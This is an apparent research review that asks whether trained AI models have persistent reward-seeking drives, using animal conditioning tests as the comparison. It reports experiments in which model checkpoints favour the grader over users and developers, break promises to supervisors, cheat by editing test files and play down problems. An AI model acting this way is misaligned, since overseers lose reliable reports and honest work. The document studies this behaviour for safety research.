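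The agents described here also lack a changing motivational state. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* represents this state as a multiplier between 0 and 1, so that food worth 10 to a hungry animal might be worth 2 to a nearly full one. A meal before the session, the most common disruptor in the pigeon experiments, lowers the multiplier. An ordinary artificial agent has no such multiplier, so its thousandth reward counts as much as its first. Unless designers add one, the meal has no equivalent in tests of the agent.

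Devaluation experiments with flavor-specific cues showed that animals can also expect a particular food. The value function in these examples contains no information about which reward is coming. Agents that plan with a model of their environment can predict this, and the tests would have to be translated differently for them.

A single value for expected reward also fails to distinguish a reward of 1 that comes half the time from a reward of 0.5 that always comes, as *Affective–associative two-process theory* points out. Animals persist longer in extinction after intermittent food, and a single value cannot explain why.

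Similar behavior in agents and animals is weak evidence that they learn in the same way, because temporal-difference learning theory grew out of research on animal conditioning. Sutton and Barto say that they do not intend their methods to reproduce the details of animal behavior. They add that researchers have done little to model how reinforcement schedules affect response rate. The test that uses these schedules therefore has the least exact equivalent in artificial agents of the four.

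One experimental advantage of artificial agents is that a researcher can make exact copies of an agent and give each copy a different test. Tan and Hackenberg's pigeons took their tests one after another and may have changed from one test to the next.

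## Which tests of trained AI models track a drive that persists and generalizes?

Researchers who test trained AI models mostly want to know how a model will behave when its developers cannot check its work. Some experiments make a model choose between conflicting aims, which resembles a preference test. Others try to disrupt a trained tendency, or look for it in tasks the model was not trained on. The comparison with animal tests is only an analogy, since nobody designed these experiments to measure conditioned reinforcement.

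### When two aims produce the same behavior

In a 2022 study by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward in a video game by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both aims lead to the same actions until someone moves the coin. An agent that ran right in every new level would seem to generalize well, but an observer could still be wrong about what it was pursuing.

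Language models raise a similar problem because an automated grader scores their answers during training. A model might write good code because users want it or because the grader rewards it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

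Developers could correct the agent in the video game by putting the coin in different places during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a longer paper by the same researchers, argues that varying the training tasks may not correct reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will score well however much the tasks vary.

### Making a model choose between the grader and its developer

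The simplest test is to tell the model in its prompt that the grader rewards one thing and the user wants another, though a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. When Højmark and colleagues ran such a test, GPT-5.5 once treated the conflict as a test and submitted the code the user preferred.

They therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning, a further round of training. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on about 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary loops. For another copy, they swapped the two preferences. The measure is

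grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them) − (rate when the leadership wants them)

If the first copy uses comprehensions 90% of the time and the other 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in favor of the grader. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

In an earlier version of the test, the documents described only one party's preference. That version failed because the models tended to assume that other parties wanted the same thing. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required comprehensions, and concluded that the leadership must want them too.

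Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Later checkpoints followed the grader more often when its preferences conflicted with those of users or the leadership, or with European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and uncertain on the other two.

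The researchers also tested honesty by requiring a model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool it needed to finish a programming task. The invented documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
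|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before the fine-tuning, so most of its gap came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. The checkpoints differed in a similar way in another test, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

This is fairly good evidence that the late checkpoint had a stronger drive than the early one to do what the grader rewards. If the documents about the grader were more convincing than the others, that should have affected both checkpoints. But all the checkpoints came from one training run, and most of the tasks were short.

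### What the choice shows about persistence

This test shows which of two conflicting aims the model follows, but not how long that aim would last. The tendency to follow the grader remained after fine-tuning on about 20 million tokens of text, but this is weak evidence of persistence because nothing in the fine-tuning penalized the tendency. A stronger test would train the late checkpoint further on tasks where following the grader's supposed preferences no longer earned reward, and measure the gap at intervals.

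The test also does not distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, but they differ by Rigoli's distinction between means and ends. A test similar to the devaluation experiments might tell them apart. The invented documents could also state that scores no longer affect training or anything else. A model that sought approval only as a means should then stop favoring the grader, while one that sought it for its own sake should continue.

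Testing whether a single behavior persists could be misleading. The late checkpoint mostly stopped breaking promises when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, so promise-breaking was easy to disrupt. But the checkpoint may have been pursuing the grader's approval both when it broke promises and when it kept them. Similarly, a rat that works for a light should abandon its lever when only another lever produces the light, and a stronger drive for the light might make it switch sooner. An experimenter therefore has to check whether the model still pursues the same outcome when its behavior changes.

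### Comparing several measures in one model

To validate the test, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. They then measured each version's preferences by asking it directly, observing its choices in new cases from the training environment, and measuring its gaps on four sets of coding tasks.

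The measures mostly agreed for the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership. The version trained to please users also favored users on short Python tasks, but it slightly favored the grader on the other three task sets. The researchers attribute this to the training rather than the test, because the original model already leaned toward the grader and the other checks had shown that this version had learned its preference least well. That explanation is plausible, and the training did shift the results toward users. Still, an experimenter who had only the coding tasks might have concluded that this model was not trying to please users.

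Models' written accounts of their motives can also differ from their actions. In separate tests of two o3 checkpoints, the models reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, a model took such actions without explicitly reasoning about the grader.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI made a broader comparison in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They ran many alignment evaluations on OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, covering deception, flattery, reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) and other behavior. The average rank correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, though still above chance. One common factor accounted for 28% of the variance, compared with 15–21% in shuffled data.

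Jagadeesh and colleagues see this as a sign that the evaluations partly reflect shared tendencies. But newer models tend to behave better, which could produce correlations between unrelated evaluations. The evaluations also measure many different things, so the low average does not show that tests of a single drive disagree.

### Persistence under pressure and further training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to train good behavior that would last. They replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and rewarded the model for showing those traits. A comparison model received the same amount of training with only the usual data.

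They then instructed the models in the prompt to give bad medical advice. The comparison model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. If we divide each score by its baseline, as in a test of resistance to change, the comparison model kept 36% of its score and the trait-trained model kept 74%. Instructions to give careful advice helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions.

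In another experiment, the researchers used further training as the disruptor. They fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how far the models' scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall in the model without reinforcement learning | Fall in the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
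| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behavior rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model lost nearly as much as the other model on the two health evaluations, where the fine-tuning directly opposed its earlier training. It lost much less than the other model on the remaining three evaluations. The earlier training therefore did more to stop bad behavior from spreading than to preserve the behavior that the fine-tuning targeted.

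Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the other model in this comparison had received no reinforcement learning, so any long period of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. Longer training also made the simple policies in the previous section more resistant. The experiment with harmful instructions is better evidence about the traits because its two models had received equal training.

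Removing examples of a behavior from the training data is another way to disrupt it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that pass from one model to another when developers train a new model on an older model's answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the older model's answers with a different model's removed two of the traits, a confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived scenario, but dropping the prompts entirely did not. A tendency can thus appear in a new model that developers never rewarded for it, and it can be hard to filter out. The pigeon experiments have no clear counterpart to this kind of persistence.

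### Does the tendency transfer to new tasks?

The trait-trained model did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 evaluations outside its training, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30, and the model did significantly worse on three. Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained another model with trait data only from health conversations, and it improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On one of those, which gave models impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

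A control experiment makes it unlikely that the conversations alone caused the improvement. The model improved significantly on seven of ten evaluations when it was rewarded for the traits, but on none when it was trained on the same conversations and rewarded for general helpfulness.

The effect may depend on the model. Samyani and Jozdien (*Beneficial Trait RL*, 2026) reproduced the main results with open training data on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

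Even broad transfer is not enough to show a drive, because a model that admits uncertainty in medicine, law and engineering may have a general style of answering without pursuing any particular outcome. Better evidence would be a model finding new ways to reach the same outcome.

Two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained on coding tasks come closer to this. Both learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. Højmark and colleagues gave them the choice test described above, in which the grader's supposed preference concerned only coding style, not cheating. For comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favor of the grader was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

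Changing coding style was a new way to please the grader, so this result partly resembles the new-response test. However, the model learned which style the grader rewards by reading the documents, not from the consequences of its own actions.

### Why varied training may favor general strategies

Training can spread a tendency that developers never meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

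change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes the probability of that response. Suppose 20% of a model's responses follow a user's hint, and a training step multiplies the probability of those responses by 1.2 and of all others by 0.95. The covariance is then 0.04, so hint-following rises from 20% to 24%. The rise is the same whether the reward was for following hints or for something that usually went with it.

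Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints, rewarding only correct answers. When at least half of the training hints were correct, the model followed almost every *incorrect* hint in a separate test. With four options, following a hint that is right half the time gives the correct answer twice as often as guessing, so this strategy helped a model that was bad at arithmetic. Like the agent that ran right, the model learned a behavior that was correlated with reward in training and kept doing it when it no longer helped.

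A strategy that works in many tasks has a further advantage, because training strengthens it in all of them. Suppose a model can succeed at each task either by a trick that works only there or by a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Each trick starts with 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy, and every training step multiplies the weight of each successful strategy by 1.01. After 1,000 steps on one task, the trick still has 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy. If the steps are instead spread evenly over 20 tasks, each trick grows for only 50 steps, while the general strategy grows for all 1,000 and ends up with about 13 times the weight of any one trick.

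This example assumes that what the model learns about the general strategy in one task transfers fully to the others. *Physics of RL* uses a different toy model to reach the same hypothesis, that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that toy model, enough diversity can compensate for reward-seeking being very rare at first. Reward-seeking must still occur sometimes, because selection cannot increase a trait that never appears, as Soubki and colleagues show.

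Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Researchers could use such measurements to test explanations like this one. The o3 results fit the explanation but are not a test of it, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later checkpoints from one run and did not vary how diverse the training was.

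### One model, four tests

None of these experiments gives one model all four of the tests used with animals. Researchers could run all four on a small language model trained on simple office tasks. One command would produce the message "amber" in some tasks, and another would produce "slate" in others. A reward of 1 would follow amber 80% of the time and slate 40% of the time. Each slate task would also start with a reward of 0.4 whatever the model did, so that the average total reward would be 0.8 in both kinds of task. A third message, unrelated to reward, would serve as a control.

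The researchers would train the model with a value function that uses bootstrapping, and keep that value function for the tests. They would then make copies of the model and give each copy one test.

| Test | What happens in the test | Learning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New response | An unfamiliar tool produces one of the messages but no reward | On | Uses of the tool, compared with the control message |
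| Response rate | The usual command is available among other actions | Off | Uses per task |
| Choice | The amber and slate commands are both available | Off | Share of choices |
| Resistance to change | A different action now earns the reward | On | Share of baseline use that remains |

In half of the training runs, the model would get much more training on the slate command, until it used slate more reliably than the amber command. If a language model behaves like the simple agents in the previous section, the tests of choice and resistance to change should then favor slate. The new-response test should still favor amber, because amber predicts more reward. If all four tests favored amber even in these runs, that would strongly support the claim that they measure a single value.

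To look for a drive, the researchers would also have to repeat the tests after many tasks in which the messages came without reward, and in settings unlike the office tasks. They would need several separately trained models, since ten copies of one model share the same training history and are more like one subject than ten. Swapping the two words between runs would control for any preference the model already had for one of them.

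The experiment could also include a disruptor similar to feeding an animal before a session. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI models some of what they want when this is easy to do, and suggests that reward-seeking may be such a case. Researchers could guarantee a model a high score before the test and see whether it then did less to please the grader. If it did just as much, satiation would be a poor disruptor for that model, and the proposal might not work for it either.

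### How much evidence does a drive require?

One could require several tests to agree before saying that a model has a drive. The agent that ran right shows why, since the same behavior can come from different aims. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that an AI that wants a high reward on its current task is only one of several plausible types, and that related motives carry different risks. A test that detects all of these motives without distinguishing them would not tell developers which risk they face.

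A model that breaks its promise to a supervisor can do harm whether or not it has a drive. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that current AIs write the expected test answers into their code, train on test data and play down problems in order to score well. It describes this misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but a reason for substantial concern.

The disagreement is partly about words. Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, use "motivation" for a description of an AI's behavior that helps predict its decisions. A tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code counts, even if the AI has no coherent long-term goal. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suspects that the current vocabulary holds research back and proposes describing the computations that influence a model's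 actions. A description such as "looks for the grading script when a task mentions tests" might predict a model's behavior better than "has a drive for reward". Simon and colleagues object to response strength for a similar reason.

Requiring all four tests to agree would be too strict, because a model trained with GRPO would fail the new-response test even if it pursued the same outcome in many settings and kept doing so through further training. But a single persistent and general behavior is not enough to identify a drive, because it may not reveal which outcome the model is pursuing. To determine that, researchers also need at least one test in which the possible aims conflict.

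In such a test, the late o3 checkpoint favored the grader in both coding style and honesty, but nobody tried to train the tendency away. The trait-trained models kept much of their good behavior under pressure and showed it in new tasks, but the evaluations did not identify an outcome they were pursuing. Neither case meets the full standard for a drive. Developers still have good reason to act on the o3 result, because a model that is honest mainly when it expects the grader to reward honesty may be dishonest otherwise.
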